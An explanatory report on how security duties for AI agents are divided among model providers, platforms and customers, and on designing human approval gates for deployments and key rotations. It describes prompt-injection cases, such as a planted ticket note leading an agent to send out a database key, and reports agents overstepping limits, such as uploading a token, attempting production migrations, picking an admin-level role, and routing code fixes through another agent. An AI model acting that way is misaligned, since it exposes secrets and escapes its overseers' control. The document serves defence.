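Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides the security work according to what the customer rents. A customer that rents bare infrastructure has to secure the operating system, network controls, applications and data. If it rents a platform for building software, the provider secures the operating system. The customer has the least to do when it rents a finished product such as Microsoft 365.

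Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, describes how a wrongly configured storage area at the company Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records in June 2017. Amazon's systems had worked properly, but the customer had not switched on the available access controls. Under the rule, the customer was clearly responsible, because the fault lay in one setting that was the customer's to change.

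### Why agents strain the rule

Suppose a planted note in a ticket leads the ticket agent to read the database key and send it out. The model followed the note. The harness passed the ticket on without filtering it. The connector, the software that links the agent to the ticket system, fetched an attachment that the repair didn't need. A permission setting let the test environment contact any address. Four companies may have supplied the model, the harness, the connector and the setting, and each can reasonably argue that the other three should have stopped the theft.

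Amazon can also test its virtualisation layer without knowing what its customers will store, because a file in rented storage should have no effect on how that layer works. Model providers lack this advantage because the text that a customer lets into an agent changes what the model does. A provider can't test its model against every ticket that strangers will write, and a customer can't tell from its own settings how the model will react to one. Pik adds that a rented computer does not remember yesterday's instructions or decide by itself to call another company's service.

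### CoSAI's five layers

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is the most detailed attempt to adapt the cloud rule to AI systems. It was approved in May 2026, and its contributors include Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and IBM. The framework divides a system into five layers and lists the parties who must hold evidence that each layer is under control.

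| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party in CoSAI's list of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Decisions on how to use the system, and legal duties | The organisation that uses it |
| Information | The data the system may use | The organisation and the model provider |
| Application | The product built around the model, with its tools and safeguards | The application developer and the agent platform's provider |
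| Platform | The services that host and run the model | The cloud or platform provider and the model provider |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The model provider |

CoSAI uses two terms from project management, "responsible" and "accountable". In their usual sense, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. For example, CoSAI makes the platform provider responsible for managing identities and access, but the organisation using the system accountable for it. An application developer is responsible for building a way for a person to stop an agent, and the organisation is accountable for the policy on using it. At the software company, the platform provider would run the login system, but the head of security would have to explain why the ticket agent had a key to the live database.

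CoSAI uses "accountable" and "responsible" inconsistently, however. Its table for the application layer makes the developer accountable for safety systems and the organisation responsible for them, although CoSAI elsewhere expects the developer to build these controls. In its announcement of the framework, CoSAI (2026) promises exactly one "responsible" party for each component, but in the framework itself it calls for exactly one "accountable" party. A company that copies these tables into its supplier agreements should define both words first.

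The customer's share of the work also grows with how much it builds. For a managed application such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, the provider supplies everything from the model to the plugins and safety systems. The customer configures the application, governs its own data and trains its staff. On a platform for building agents, the customer also defines the agent's workflow and boundaries, chooses its tools and decides when a person must step in. A customer that runs a model on rented machines is also responsible for safeguards, monitoring and the model's safety, while the provider manages the computers, storage and network.

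### The shift as agents gain autonomy

CoSAI also ties accountability to how independently an agent works, using six levels adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. At levels 0 and 1, a person starts every action, and the user or the organisation keeps primary accountability. At level 2, the agent acts after a person has approved its plan, and at level 3, it works within set limits while a person watches. At both levels, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the application developer, who has to build the approval steps or enforce the limits. At levels 4 and 5, people deal only with exceptions or review the results afterwards, and the provider of the agent platform shares accountability with the developer. The organisation remains accountable for the limits on what the agent may do and for when staff must intervene.

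The ticket agent falls between levels 2 and 3. It edits code and runs tests without asking, which is close to level 3, but a person must approve its changes and releases, which is closer to level 2. The software company is accountable at either level, because it is both the application developer and the organisation that uses the agent. If the company dropped the developer's review and the release manager's approval, the agent would move to level 4, and the platform provider would become jointly accountable even though it had no say in removing those checks. A provider could reasonably object to that unless it can limit how much autonomy a customer gives an agent.

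### Four duties in one attack

CoSAI works through a prompt injection that gets past the safeguards of a customer-service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. It gives separate duties to four parties:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider is accountable for protections in the infrastructure that contain the damage, such as keeping different customers' processes apart.
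- The application developer is accountable for safeguards, checks on input, and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot may use, and having a procedure for incidents.

CoSAI wants people to stop asking "whose fault is this?" and to ask which controls failed and who has to repair each one.

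That works well for access controls, provided someone has written down what the chatbot may read. If the organisation permitted it to read order histories but not home addresses, and it read home addresses, the developer's control failed. If nobody wrote anything down, the developer and the organisation could still blame each other. The software company holds both roles for the ticket agent, so any dispute would be internal, perhaps between the head of security and the team that set the agent up.

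The model provider's duty is harder to define. Every successful injection is in some sense a failure of the model, but the provider can only make such failures rarer. In practice, the provider is accountable for testing how susceptible the model is to injection, publishing the results and improving the next version. A customer can hold the provider to all of that, but it is a weaker duty than correcting a faulty access rule, because an attack could still succeed even if the provider had done everything required.

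### "Exactly one accountable party"

CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but in its list of evidence, three of the five layers have two. At the two highest levels of autonomy, CoSAI explicitly describes accountability as shared.

The contradiction is clearest in CoSAI's matrix of operating models, which has one entry for the customer and one for the provider for each layer and each way of buying AI. The provider's entry is always "provider-managed", meaning that the provider owns and operates the layer. The customer's entry is usually "shared" or "customer-owned", and "customer-owned" means that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. For a system that the customer hosts on rented infrastructure, CoSAI labels all five layers both "provider-managed" and "customer-owned", so by its own definitions each party fully owns every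 layer.

A second matrix assigns accountability for the text that enters the model. Customers are accountable for what their users type, and model providers for built-in safety instructions. For agents built on a platform, accountability for retrieved documents is "shared". Those documents include tickets, so no single party is accountable for the text most likely to carry an attack. In a managed application, CoSAI makes the application's developer accountable for retrieved documents, but the developer cannot know which tickets a customer will connect.

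CoSAI's more detailed tables suggest dividing responsibility by activity. For a self-hosted system, for instance, they assign computers, storage and network to the provider, and the operating system, safeguards and monitoring to the customer. These are different jobs within one layer, and each can have its own owner. CoSAI states its principle for both components and activities, and the version for activities is workable. If one company builds a sandbox and another decides which addresses it may contact, the sandbox can't have a single accountable party, but each of those two jobs can.

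### How Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum and Microsoft divide the work

Anthropic does not assign an owner to any of its four components (the model, the harness, the tools and the environment), although commentators sometimes treat them as a similar division of ownership. Pik, for example, claims that Anthropic gives the model to its provider and leaves the other three to the organisation that uses the agent. Anthropic describes each component as both a source of capability and a possible point of oversight, and states that security depends on "choices made by every party involved". It lists its own work, which includes training the model, monitoring traffic for attacks and hiring outside testers. It also asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent, which gives them some of the work on the last three components, but nowhere near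 all of it.

Pik's version would also be wrong for some of Anthropic's own products. For example, Anthropic builds Claude Cowork's harness and supplies the proxy for its remote version. Pik has a commercial reason to read the text that way, because he is chief technology officer of Backslash, which sells software for securing the three components he assigns to customers.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief divides security work by group instead of by component. The five groups are developers of the underlying models, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, third parties whose services agents use, and users. It says developers should anticipate how others will use their models and keep working on defences against prompt injection. Deployers should isolate the agent, restrict its access, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep audit logs. Third parties, such as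 online shops, may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. Users decide what to use an agent for, and the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. The brief recommends giving each group guidance for the layers it directly controls.

This principle avoids CoSAI's double ownership, but the brief applies it unevenly. It defines suppliers of tools and harnesses but lists no duties for them in its division of roles, although it later describes the harness as a natural point for monitoring and enforcement. For the ticket agent, this omission leaves out the company whose software puts each ticket into the prompt. The brief also notes that models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict, while conventional controls suit the agent's environment and its access to tools. Deployers therefore have the most dependable controls, which is a practical reason to give them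 much of the work even though the weakness is in the model.

Microsoft divides the work into three layers: the AI platform, the application and its usage. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it, although a provider may let the customer configure some controls. For Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including its plugins and safety systems. For its platform services, it shares responsibility with the customer for the model's design, tuning and integration.

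Microsoft and CoSAI also assign prompt injection differently. A 2026 Microsoft slide deck lists it among the risks of agents and applications, the layer where a customer building an agent on Microsoft's platform does much of the work. The deck puts poisoned training data and stolen models in the layer for platforms and models. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for a model's susceptibility to prompt injection. Microsoft does also call for a safety system at the platform layer that filters harmful instructions, so it doesn't leave the problem entirely to application builders.

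Microsoft advises organisations to start with managed products and build their own only when those fall short, because this minimises the expertise they need. Microsoft sells such products, but its reasoning is sound for a company without security staff. The trade-off is less visibility into the model's behaviour, which CoSAI lists among the risks of managed applications, along with dependence on the provider's safety systems.

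### What OpenAI asks of the person using a browser agent

Even in a managed product, individual users have to do some of the security work. OpenAI recommends that people who use the agent in its Atlas browser keep it in logged-out mode, where it has no access to their accounts, unless the task requires an account. If it does, OpenAI recommends logging in only to the sites involved. The agent asks for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI asks users to check before confirming that the action is correct and that any information in it is appropriate to share. It also recommends giving the agent narrow instructions, for the same reasons that apply to the ticket agent.

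In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI's head of security recommended logged-in mode mainly for well-defined actions on "very trusted sites". A trusted site can still contain text from strangers. In OpenAI's example, the planted email that made the agent resign on the user's behalf was in the user's inbox. Logged-out mode would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the agent from reading the inbox. Willison worried that OpenAI's talk of several layers of defence could give users a false sense of security, because someone will still get through if the defences only make an attack harder.

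OpenAI asks users to take precautions alongside its own security work. It lists monitoring that blocks injection attempts, link checks, isolation of the code its tools run, and rewards for researchers who report new attacks. VentureBeat's conclusion that OpenAI had pushed significant responsibility back to enterprises and their users therefore overstates what the company asks. But some of the precautions require users to judge risks they have little means of assessing. Someone reading a confirmation request can usually tell whether an email's recipient is right, but can't easily tell whether a page the agent has just opened contains planted text.

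### Who does what for the ticket agent

Suppose the software company rents an agent platform that supplies the harness and a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent runs its commands. The model comes from another company. The table below splits each control into tasks with one owner each. The last two columns show what changes if the company buys a finished product or writes its own harness.

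| Control | Suppliers answer for | The software company answers for | Change with a managed product | Change with a self-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model robustness | Model provider: training, tests and disclosure of known weaknesses | Choosing the model and repeating its own tests after an update | Product's provider chooses the model | None with a bought model; the company must retrain or replace one it hosts |
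| Filters | Platform provider: a filter that works as described | Switching it on and checking which genuine tickets it blocks | Provider runs the filter | Company selects and runs it |
| Sandbox | Platform provider: isolation and enforcement of network limits | The list of permitted destinations | Provider sets the default list | Company also builds the isolation |
| Connectors | Each connector's maker: secure code and notice of changes | Choosing connectors and reviewing their changes | Provider vets the ones it offers | Company writes or vets them all |
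| Permissions | Platform provider: enforcing the settings | Deciding what the agent may read and change | Company can choose only from the provider's options | Company also enforces them |
| Credentials | Platform provider: keeping stored keys out of the agent's reach | Issuing narrow keys and cancelling them | None | Company also stores the keys |
| Logs | Platform provider: recording prompts, tool calls and the model version | Recording activity in its own systems and reading both sets | Provider decides which records to share | Company keeps all records outside the model provider's service |
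| Approval gates | Platform provider: pausing tool calls that need approval | Deciding what needs approval and who may give it; blocking releases in its deployment system | None for releases | Company also builds the pause |

Some tasks stay with the software company whichever product it chooses. Only the company can decide which parts of its code a repair may touch, which database the key should open and who may release a change. It also has to design the approval gates, which no supplier can do for it. Other tasks depend on the product. A company that writes its own harness has to provide the filter, the sandbox and the pause.

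Hosting an open-weight model changes the first row most. The company would be accountable for the model's weakness to injection and would have the legal right to train the model against it. But training on the scale of GPT-Red is far beyond a company that sells a web application, so it would more realistically wait for a better model and switch.

Connectors need attention because they can change after the company has approved them. Pik describes a team that checked its connections and found 14 servers. Three had updates from the previous week that nobody had reviewed, and one had gained a new capability since the team approved it. If the ticket agent had a connector that could only read tickets, and that connector gained the ability to reply to them, a thief would have a way to send data out. The maker should announce such a change, but only the software company can decide whether the agent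 should have the new ability.

Inside the company, each task in the third column needs a named owner. The head of security could own the list of permitted destinations, and the release manager could own the rule on releases. CoSAI's plan for the first 30 days begins with listing all AI systems and their suppliers, then finding tasks that nobody owns. Such gaps are likely where staff assume that a supplier handles the task. For instance, a support engineer may believe that the platform's provider checks all connector updates, when it checks only those for connectors in its own directory.

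### A weakness the customer can't inspect or repair

Customers can fairly complain that all these schemes leave them to manage the consequences of a flaw that only the provider can study closely. OpenAI trains its internal attacker with the Atlas agent's private reasoning and says this gives it an advantage over external attackers. Customers can't see that reasoning either. VentureBeat says most organisations can't see how their agents reason and can't afford automated attack testing of this kind. If the ticket agent obeys a planted note, the software company can read the ticket and the tool calls, but it can't find out why the model treated the note as an instruction, and it can't retrain the model.

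Providers answer that they don't know what their customers have connected. A model provider can't tell whether a database that an agent can access with a key holds invented test records or every customer's address, or whether a release manager will see the agent's changes. Oracle, for example, says that the security of agents on its platform also depends on how customers configure them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that the damage from a failure depends on the permissions a user has granted.

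Both arguments are correct, but they concern different parts of the risk. The provider has more influence over how often attacks on the model succeed, while the customer has more influence over how much damage they do. So it is reasonable to ask the software company to restrict the database key, which it can do without understanding the model, but less reasonable to tell it that careful configuration will make up for a weak model. Permissions can't separate good edits to the login code from harmful ones, so the company depends on its own reviewers and the model's robustness for that part of the risk.

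Responsibility for default settings is harder to assign, because the provider chooses them and the customer can change them. Antigravity's default list of permitted destinations, for example, included a public site for collecting data. Under a strict reading of the cloud rule, any customer who left that list unchanged would be to blame, just as Deep Root Analytics is for its storage settings. But a customer has less reason to suspect a list of approved addresses than an open storage area, and the provider is better placed to know what each address accepts. It seems fairer to hold the provider responsible for the settings it ships and the customer responsible for any access it adds.

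Many customers depend on those defaults. VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisations had bought and installed dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. Only 34.7 percent said yes, and the rest said no or couldn't confirm it. Those other organisations may have had protections the question didn't cover, such as narrow permissions or network limits, but the result suggests that a provider can't assume its customers have added their own filter.

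### What each side should ask the other to prove

CoSAI lists the minimum a customer should obtain from each type of supplier. A model provider should supply model documentation and the results of attack tests. A cloud or platform provider should supply a summary of its penetration tests, commitments on incident response and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether the company's security controls worked over a period of months. An agent platform provider should also explain how its agents behave and how a person can stop them.

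A SOC 2 report can show that a provider controls which of its staff can enter its servers, but it doesn't normally measure whether an agent obeys instructions planted in a ticket. Attack tests do measure that, but Anthropic acknowledges that each company uses its own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results. The software company should therefore ask for both the attack success rates and the test conditions, including the safeguards used. It should also ask how much notice it will get before the model changes.

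A customer can produce some of the evidence itself. Microsoft recommends regular attack testing and offers two tools for it, PyRIT and the AI Red Teaming Agent. The software company could use such a tool on a copy of the ticket agent with invented tickets and a dummy key. It would learn whether its own combination of model, harness and permissions fails, but not why the model failed. If the test found a failure, the company could give the provider an example to reproduce. Its test would be much weaker than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, so a good result would be little evidence that the agent could resist a skilled attacker.

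Providers also have good reason to ask customers for evidence, although CoSAI's list of minimum requirements covers only suppliers. If the software company reports that the agent leaked a key, the model provider needs to know whether the model followed a planted instruction or the company had told it to post its settings in a reply. Microsoft recommends that every action be traceable to a version of the model, the prompt and the policy settings, and finally to a human owner. CoSAI adds the details of each tool call and any attempt to cross a boundary. With those records and the ticket, the provider could replay the attack. The company should be able to supply this evidence without handing over other people's tickets.

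The customer should also be able to show that its limits work. For the ticket agent, that means having a written list of what the agent may reach and the result of a test in which a program inside the sandbox tried and failed to contact a forbidden address. CoSAI recommends testing the means of stopping an agent every quarter at levels 2 and 3, and every month or after each release at levels 4 and 5.

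A provider with thousands of customers can't check such a list from each of them, but it can ship its platform with network access blocked and require an administrator to add each allowed destination by name. The provider would then be responsible for making the default settings safe, and the log would show who at the customer had allowed more access.

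## Which deployments and credential changes to hold for human approval

The software company has to decide for itself which of the ticket agent's actions need human approval. Requiring approval for every action would leave the agent little to do alone, and people who receive too many requests start approving them unread. If too few actions need approval, one planted note could affect the live application. The company therefore needs a way to identify which actions justify stopping to ask someone.

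### Four tests for choosing a gate

The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Clinton recommends human review of any destructive or one-way decision when an agent's connectors bring in untrusted content. Both recommendations are about damage that an action does directly. An attacker may also want an action that does no harm today but makes a later attack easier, such as creating a spare key. Four questions cover that case as well:

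1. Is the action hard to undo completely?
2. Does it affect people or systems outside the organisation?
3. Does its effect outlast the agent's session?
4. Does it widen the agent's own access?

| Action | Hard to undo | Reaches outside | Outlasts the session | Widens access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a working copy of the code | No | No | No | No |
| Propose a change | No | No | Yes | No |
| Merge a change into the main code | No | If merging starts a release | Yes | If it edits access settings |
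| Release to production | Partly | Yes | Yes | If it edits access settings |
| Read a live key | Yes | If the key leaves | Yes | Yes |
| Create a key | No | If the key leaves | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate a key | Partly | If outsiders depend on it | Yes | If the new key opens more |
| Grant a role | Partly | If an outsider gets it | Yes | If the agent gets it |
| Connect a new service | Partly | Usually | Yes | Yes |

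A release is only partly reversible. Restoring the previous version of the application may take minutes, but it can't take back data that someone copied while a login check was missing. A release can also include a migration, which changes the structure of a database and may delete data. Disclosing a key can't be undone either, and once a live key has entered the agent's prompt, the safe assumption is that it has leaked. A new key is easy to cancel, but it keeps working after the session ends until someone cancels it.

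Two or more yes answers usually justify requiring human approval. A single yes may not. For example, an agent can propose a change without approval, even though the proposal outlasts the session, because it does nothing until someone merges it. A yes to the fourth question is enough by itself, because the action changes the answers for every later action. An agent that can give itself the right to release code can then do so without the release manager's approval.

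Anthropic has seen its own agents attempt actions of this kind. One uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations on a production database, according to an Anthropic engineering post that describes the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to do this with a role that had full administrative control of the account, and an automated check stopped it. A check of the request alone would have let the action through, because the task was legitimate and the fault was in the role Claude chose.

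### What current products hold by default

The defaults below are as of late 2026 and come mainly from the suppliers' documentation. The coding defaults cover GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, the deployment rules in GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, Codex as described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and Claude Code, for which Anthropic publishes a list of blocked actions. AWS DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent are operations agents, which investigate and can repair faults in running systems. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes the Azure agent. The AWS details come from Takayama's (2026) test, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, which quotes the AWS user guide. The row on connectors describes Claude Cowork, as Clinton explains it.

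| Action | Product | Documented default | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the agent's change | Copilot cloud agent | The agent can't approve or merge | A person; the requester's approval doesn't count |
| Push to the main branch | Claude Code | Goes ahead without a prompt | No one, unless the company adds a rule |
| Run build workflows on the agent's code | Copilot cloud agent | Waits | Anyone with write access |
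| Release to production | GitHub environments | Goes ahead unless the company has named reviewers | Any one of the named reviewers |
| Release to production | Claude Code | A classifier blocks it | The user, by naming the exact action |
| Change cloud infrastructure | AWS DevOps Agent | Off; once on, every change waits | The operator |
| Change cloud infrastructure | Azure SRE Agent | Waits | An administrator of the agent |
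| Read stored keys | Codex cloud | The platform removes them before the agent starts | No one |
| Write to a store of keys | Claude Code | A classifier blocks it | The user, by naming the exact action |
| Grant a role | Claude Code | A classifier blocks it | The user, by naming the exact action |
| Grant a role | Azure SRE Agent | Waits | An administrator of the agent |
| Connect a new service | Claude Cowork | Unavailable | An administrator, then each user |
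| Change the limits on its own role | AWS DevOps Agent | The agent declines, even with approval | No one |

The approval step before a build workflow runs is easy to overlook. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically when code changes, usually to build and test it, and it may have access to tokens and other secrets. If it runs on code that an agent wrote, that code may be able to read the secrets before anyone has decided whether to merge it, so requiring approval only for the merge would be too late to protect them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so workflows don't run on its code until a person starts them. Repository administrators can turn this requirement off to get test results sooner.

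GitHub's gate on releases depends much more on how the customer configures it. A company can attach rules to an environment, which is a named target such as production. The rules can require approval from one of up to six listed people or teams. Unless the company changes the settings, whoever started a deployment can also approve it, and administrators can bypass the rules. An agent working with an administrator's credentials may therefore be able to bypass the gate. On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories, so a company with private code on one of those plans needs a different gate.

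Claude Code now starts ordinary interactive sessions in auto mode by default, with a second model, the classifier, reviewing most risky actions in place of the user. The user can clear many of the classifier's blocks by specifically asking for the action. Permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, counts only if the user names the branch, and it normally covers one push. This is a reasonable check on an agent that has misunderstood its task, but the person who set the task also clears the block, so no second person reviews the action.

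The published list also leaves gaps that matter for the ticket agent. It includes deleting a test that guards a login, but not removing a login check that no test covers. It also permits pushes to the main branch. Anthropic explains how to add a rule that requires the user's approval before each push, but warns that the rule matches only commands that begin in the expected way, so a push with an extra option near the start goes through without a prompt. A company that wants a dependable control should protect the branch in the service that stores the code, which checks every push however the agent writes the command.

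Codex relies more on its sandbox. By default it has no network access and can change files only in its working folder, and it needs the user's approval to go beyond either limit. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex also prompts the user before calling any connected tool labelled as destructive. This check depends on the tool's maker labelling it correctly, so a deletion tool without the label may run without that prompt.

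In the Azure product, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, according to Microsoft. These include granting a role, which Microsoft lists among the commands that need approval. The rule that only the agent's administrators can approve comes from an unofficial guide, also called *Run Modes*. A company that connects the agent to other systems has to find out separately what holds the agent's actions there.

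### What suppliers recommend beyond their defaults

Anthropic says auto mode reduces risk for most users, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The default settings provide the classifier but not this human review, so customers have to arrange it.

Microsoft recommends requiring human approval for production incidents and security alerts, and letting the agent act alone on routine health checks and faults in test systems. It advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then stop requiring approval for the kinds of task they consistently approve. Several weeks of good proposals are evidence that the agent understands the system, but only weak evidence of how it would handle an attack, because there may have been none in that time. For an agent that reads text from outsiders, it would be safer to drop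 the approval requirement only for actions that do little damage when they go wrong.

If an agent uses web search results, Clinton would have a person send any email it drafts that leaves the organisation. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that permissions could last for a single task, with the system revoking them immediately afterwards. The Forum calls this approach promising but not established, and warns that it fits poorly with recurring work such as a daily calendar update.

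Suppliers disagree on how many approvals a change should need. AWS demonstrates a pipeline in which one agent diagnoses a fault, another writes the repair, and deployment starts when a person approves the proposed change, which is the only human step. Having a single approval saves time, but whoever reviews the code also decides when it goes live, perhaps without thinking of it as a release. One mistake by that reviewer is enough to deploy a bad change.

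### A gate the agent cannot satisfy itself

Software outside the model has to enforce the approval gate, and Anthropic notes that the harness does this in Claude Code. Enforcing the gate in the system that carries out the action is stronger still, because it covers every route to that system. For example, some companies have automation that starts a release when someone posts a comment such as "/deploy" under a proposed change. An agent with no deployment tool could start a release there just by commenting, so Claude Code's classifier blocks such comments. If the deployment system itself requires the release manager's approval, it will hold the release however it was requested. CoSAI gives the agent platform's provider primary responsibility for safety controls on tool calls, but the gate on releases belongs in the software company's own deployment system.

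The agent must also be unable to weaken the approval rules. Codex keeps its settings folder read-only, and Claude Code ignores auto mode rules stored in the project's files, where an attacker could plant an exception. However, Claude Code accepts exceptions from a developer's personal settings, and these can override some of the company's rules. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the company's centrally managed settings, which lower-level settings can't override.

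Next, the approval has to apply to one exact action. Suppose the release manager approves a repair on Monday and the agent changes two more lines on Tuesday. If the system remembers only that the repair has approval, it will release code that the release manager never saw. To prevent this, it can store a fingerprint of the approved code. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value that software calculates from a file, and in practice any edit to the file produces a different one. Just before a release, the deployment system should confirm that:

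- the action and the target are the ones in the approval;
- the fingerprint of the code matches the approved fingerprint;
- the approver is on the list of permitted approvers and did not request the action;
- the approval has not expired, and nobody has used it before.

If any check fails, the system should ask for a new approval. GitHub does something similar for code review, where new commits cancel an earlier approval. Approving a plan is a looser control than approving a finished change. Anthropic offers a mode in which the user reviews the agent's whole plan before it starts, and finds that users most want to exercise judgement at this level. This mode suits a long series of harmless edits, but a plan to "update the login service" doesn't specify what the update will contain, so the finished change still needs its own approval.

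An approval that expires is less likely to be used at the wrong moment. AWS says approvals in one of its automation services stay valid for seven days. That seems long for the ticket agent, since the main code may change many times in a week. A few hours would be enough if the release manager is at work.

### How AWS issues permission for one change

AWS DevOps Agent, which became able to make changes in August 2026, is the clearest example of an agent that gets permission only after approval. The customer first assigns the agent a role, which limits what it can ever do. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* describes the ready-made role as one for changes that an operator has approved. Takayama shows that this role allows nearly everything except the services that manage identities and access, where it grants only a few permissions, mostly to look up information.

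The agent doesn't work with that role directly. When it wants to make a change, it pauses and shows the operator the proposed operation. The operator's answer, according to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, can carry identifiers for the paused tool call and for the approval request, so the service can match the decision to that call. After approval, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second policy that covers only the approved operation and the resources it affects. If R is the set of operations the role allows and S is the set in this second policy, the agent can perform only:

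R ∩ S

AWS also maintains a list of operations that the agent supports. Even a role that allows everything gives the agent no operations outside that list, and one approval gives it only a very small part of the list.

Takayama tried this with two staged faults. In one, someone had deleted a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent found the cause and proposed restoring the rule. The role allowed this and Takayama wanted it done, but the agent could not do it because the operation was not on AWS's list. In the other, a missing network route had cut off the application. The agent asked for permission to add the route, Takayama pressed Approve, and the application recovered. The two trials show that the mechanism works in ordinary use, but neither tested it against an attacker, and the same person requested and approved the repair.

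The agent refuses three kinds of action even if the operator approves them. It won't delete resources, which AWS wants people to do with their own credentials. It won't change the boundaries that limit its permissions, and it won't pass a role to another service, because that service might then do what the agent can't. The last two would fail the fourth test. For actions like these, refusing outright is better than asking for approval, because agents rarely need them and a single mistaken approval could undo all the other limits.

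Short-lived credentials can also protect a release. GitHub withholds a protected environment's secrets until a reviewer approves the job. In an AWS sample system for giving people temporary access, AWS issues credentials that expire after a set time and logs who used them. If a release combines both measures, a hijacked agent has no release credential to steal before approval, and one stolen afterwards soon stops working.

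### Who counts as a different approver

When Copilot writes a change, GitHub does not count the requester's approval towards the repository's required approvals. Without this rule, a developer could have an agent write code, approve it as a reviewer, and get it into the product without anyone else reviewing it. The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals, so the company has to require at least one.

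When the ticket agent asks for a deployment, it is less obvious who the requester is, because the system may record the agent's own account as the requester. A rule against approving one's own deployment would then let the support engineer who assigned the ticket approve the release. The company should count everyone who started the work as a requester, including the support engineer. The reporter has no account in the deployment system and cannot approve anything, but wrote much of what the agent acted on.

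Software can also give approvals. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number required. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. OpenAI lets customers send Codex's approval requests to a reviewing agent instead of the user, and GitHub lets outside services, such as monitoring products, approve deployments.

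An AI reviewer is only weakly independent of the agent if it reads the same planted text. Claude Code reduces this problem by leaving tool results out of what it sends to its classifier, so a note in a ticket can't reach the classifier directly. But an AI code reviewer has to read the code, which may also contain comments left by an attacker. For the ticket agent, it would be reasonable to let software approve corrections to help pages and to require a person to approve any change to the login code or to access.

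### The incident-response agent after its upgrade

Human approval should be tied to the change rather than to a particular agent. Anthropic's incident-response agent, for example, had no access to code, but after a model upgrade it began asking another agent for code fixes.

The staff later read the agent's recorded reasoning from the first such incident. After finishing its assigned work, the agent had considered whether it could repair the fault itself. It asked another agent to make the repair, an internal system that writes code changes and submits them for review, so a person checked the repair before it went live.

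No approval step separated the two agents. Judging by its tools, the first agent couldn't produce a code change, and until the upgrade that had been true in practice. The review still applied because it covered every change to the code, whoever had asked for it. If Anthropic had required approval only for changes requested by agents with a coding tool, this one might have gone through without review.

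The case ended well and involved no attacker. Clinton treats it as evidence that the controls worked, which is fair for the review. It is weaker evidence about the conversation between the agents, which people could see in Slack but didn't have to approve. Anthropic now regularly uses this kind of cooperation in its incident response, with staff watching. It also relies on the same review for an internal agent that, by July 2026, was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. The agent works on temporary machines with no access to production keys, and a person reviews each change before it goes in.

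The software company should trace which other agents and automated systems the ticket agent can reach. If the ticket agent can post in a channel where a deployment agent takes requests, it can in effect trigger deployments. Requiring human approval in the deployment system itself is simpler than trying to predict every such route.

### One change from ticket to production

Take the ticket about a login fault again, with the gates in place:

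1. The support engineer assigns the ticket and names the fault and the folder with the login code. The agent edits its working copy and runs its tests without asking anyone.
2. The agent proposes a change. The build workflow waits while a developer looks for edits to the build scripts, the workflow files or the list of outside packages. The developer then starts the build.
3. The developer reads the rest of the change and asks for a correction. The agent submits a new version, which cancels any approval so far, and the next build waits too.
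4. The developer approves the final version and merges it. The support engineer's approval would not have counted.
5. The agent requests a deployment. The deployment system records the fingerprint of the merged code, the target and an expiry four hours away.
6. The release manager approves. The system calculates the fingerprint again. If another change has gone in since the request, the fingerprints differ and the release manager has to look again.
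7. The release job receives a credential that works for this release and then expires. The agent never receives it.

The developer judges whether the code is right, while the release manager confirms that this is the version the developer approved and that it is a good time to release it. If the developer misses a removed login check, no later step is designed to catch it, because the gates guarantee only that unreviewed code can't go live.

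Three approvals for one repair may be too many for a company that handles 2,000 tickets a month. It could require all three only for changes to folders that contain logins, payments and access settings, and let a merge start the release automatically for other changes. The approval before a build should stay as long as the build environment contains keys. If the company removes the keys and blocks the environment's network access, workflows can run without approval.

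### One key rotation

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and cancelling the old one. Whoever creates the new key might leak it or give it more access than the old one had, and cancelling the old key too soon stops every system that still uses it.

Suppose the ticket agent finds that the key to the test database is due for replacement. It submits a request that lists the key, the database, the new key's permissions and the systems that depend on the key. The head of security checks that the permissions match those of the current key and approves the request. The approval lasts two days and covers only this replacement.

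A small program outside the agent's environment replaces the key. Its credential lets it manage only that key. It creates the new key and puts it in the proxy that holds the agent's keys. The agent never sees either key. It runs its tests through the proxy, and if they fail, the program switches back to the old key, which still works. When the database's log shows no use of the old key for a day, the program cancels it.

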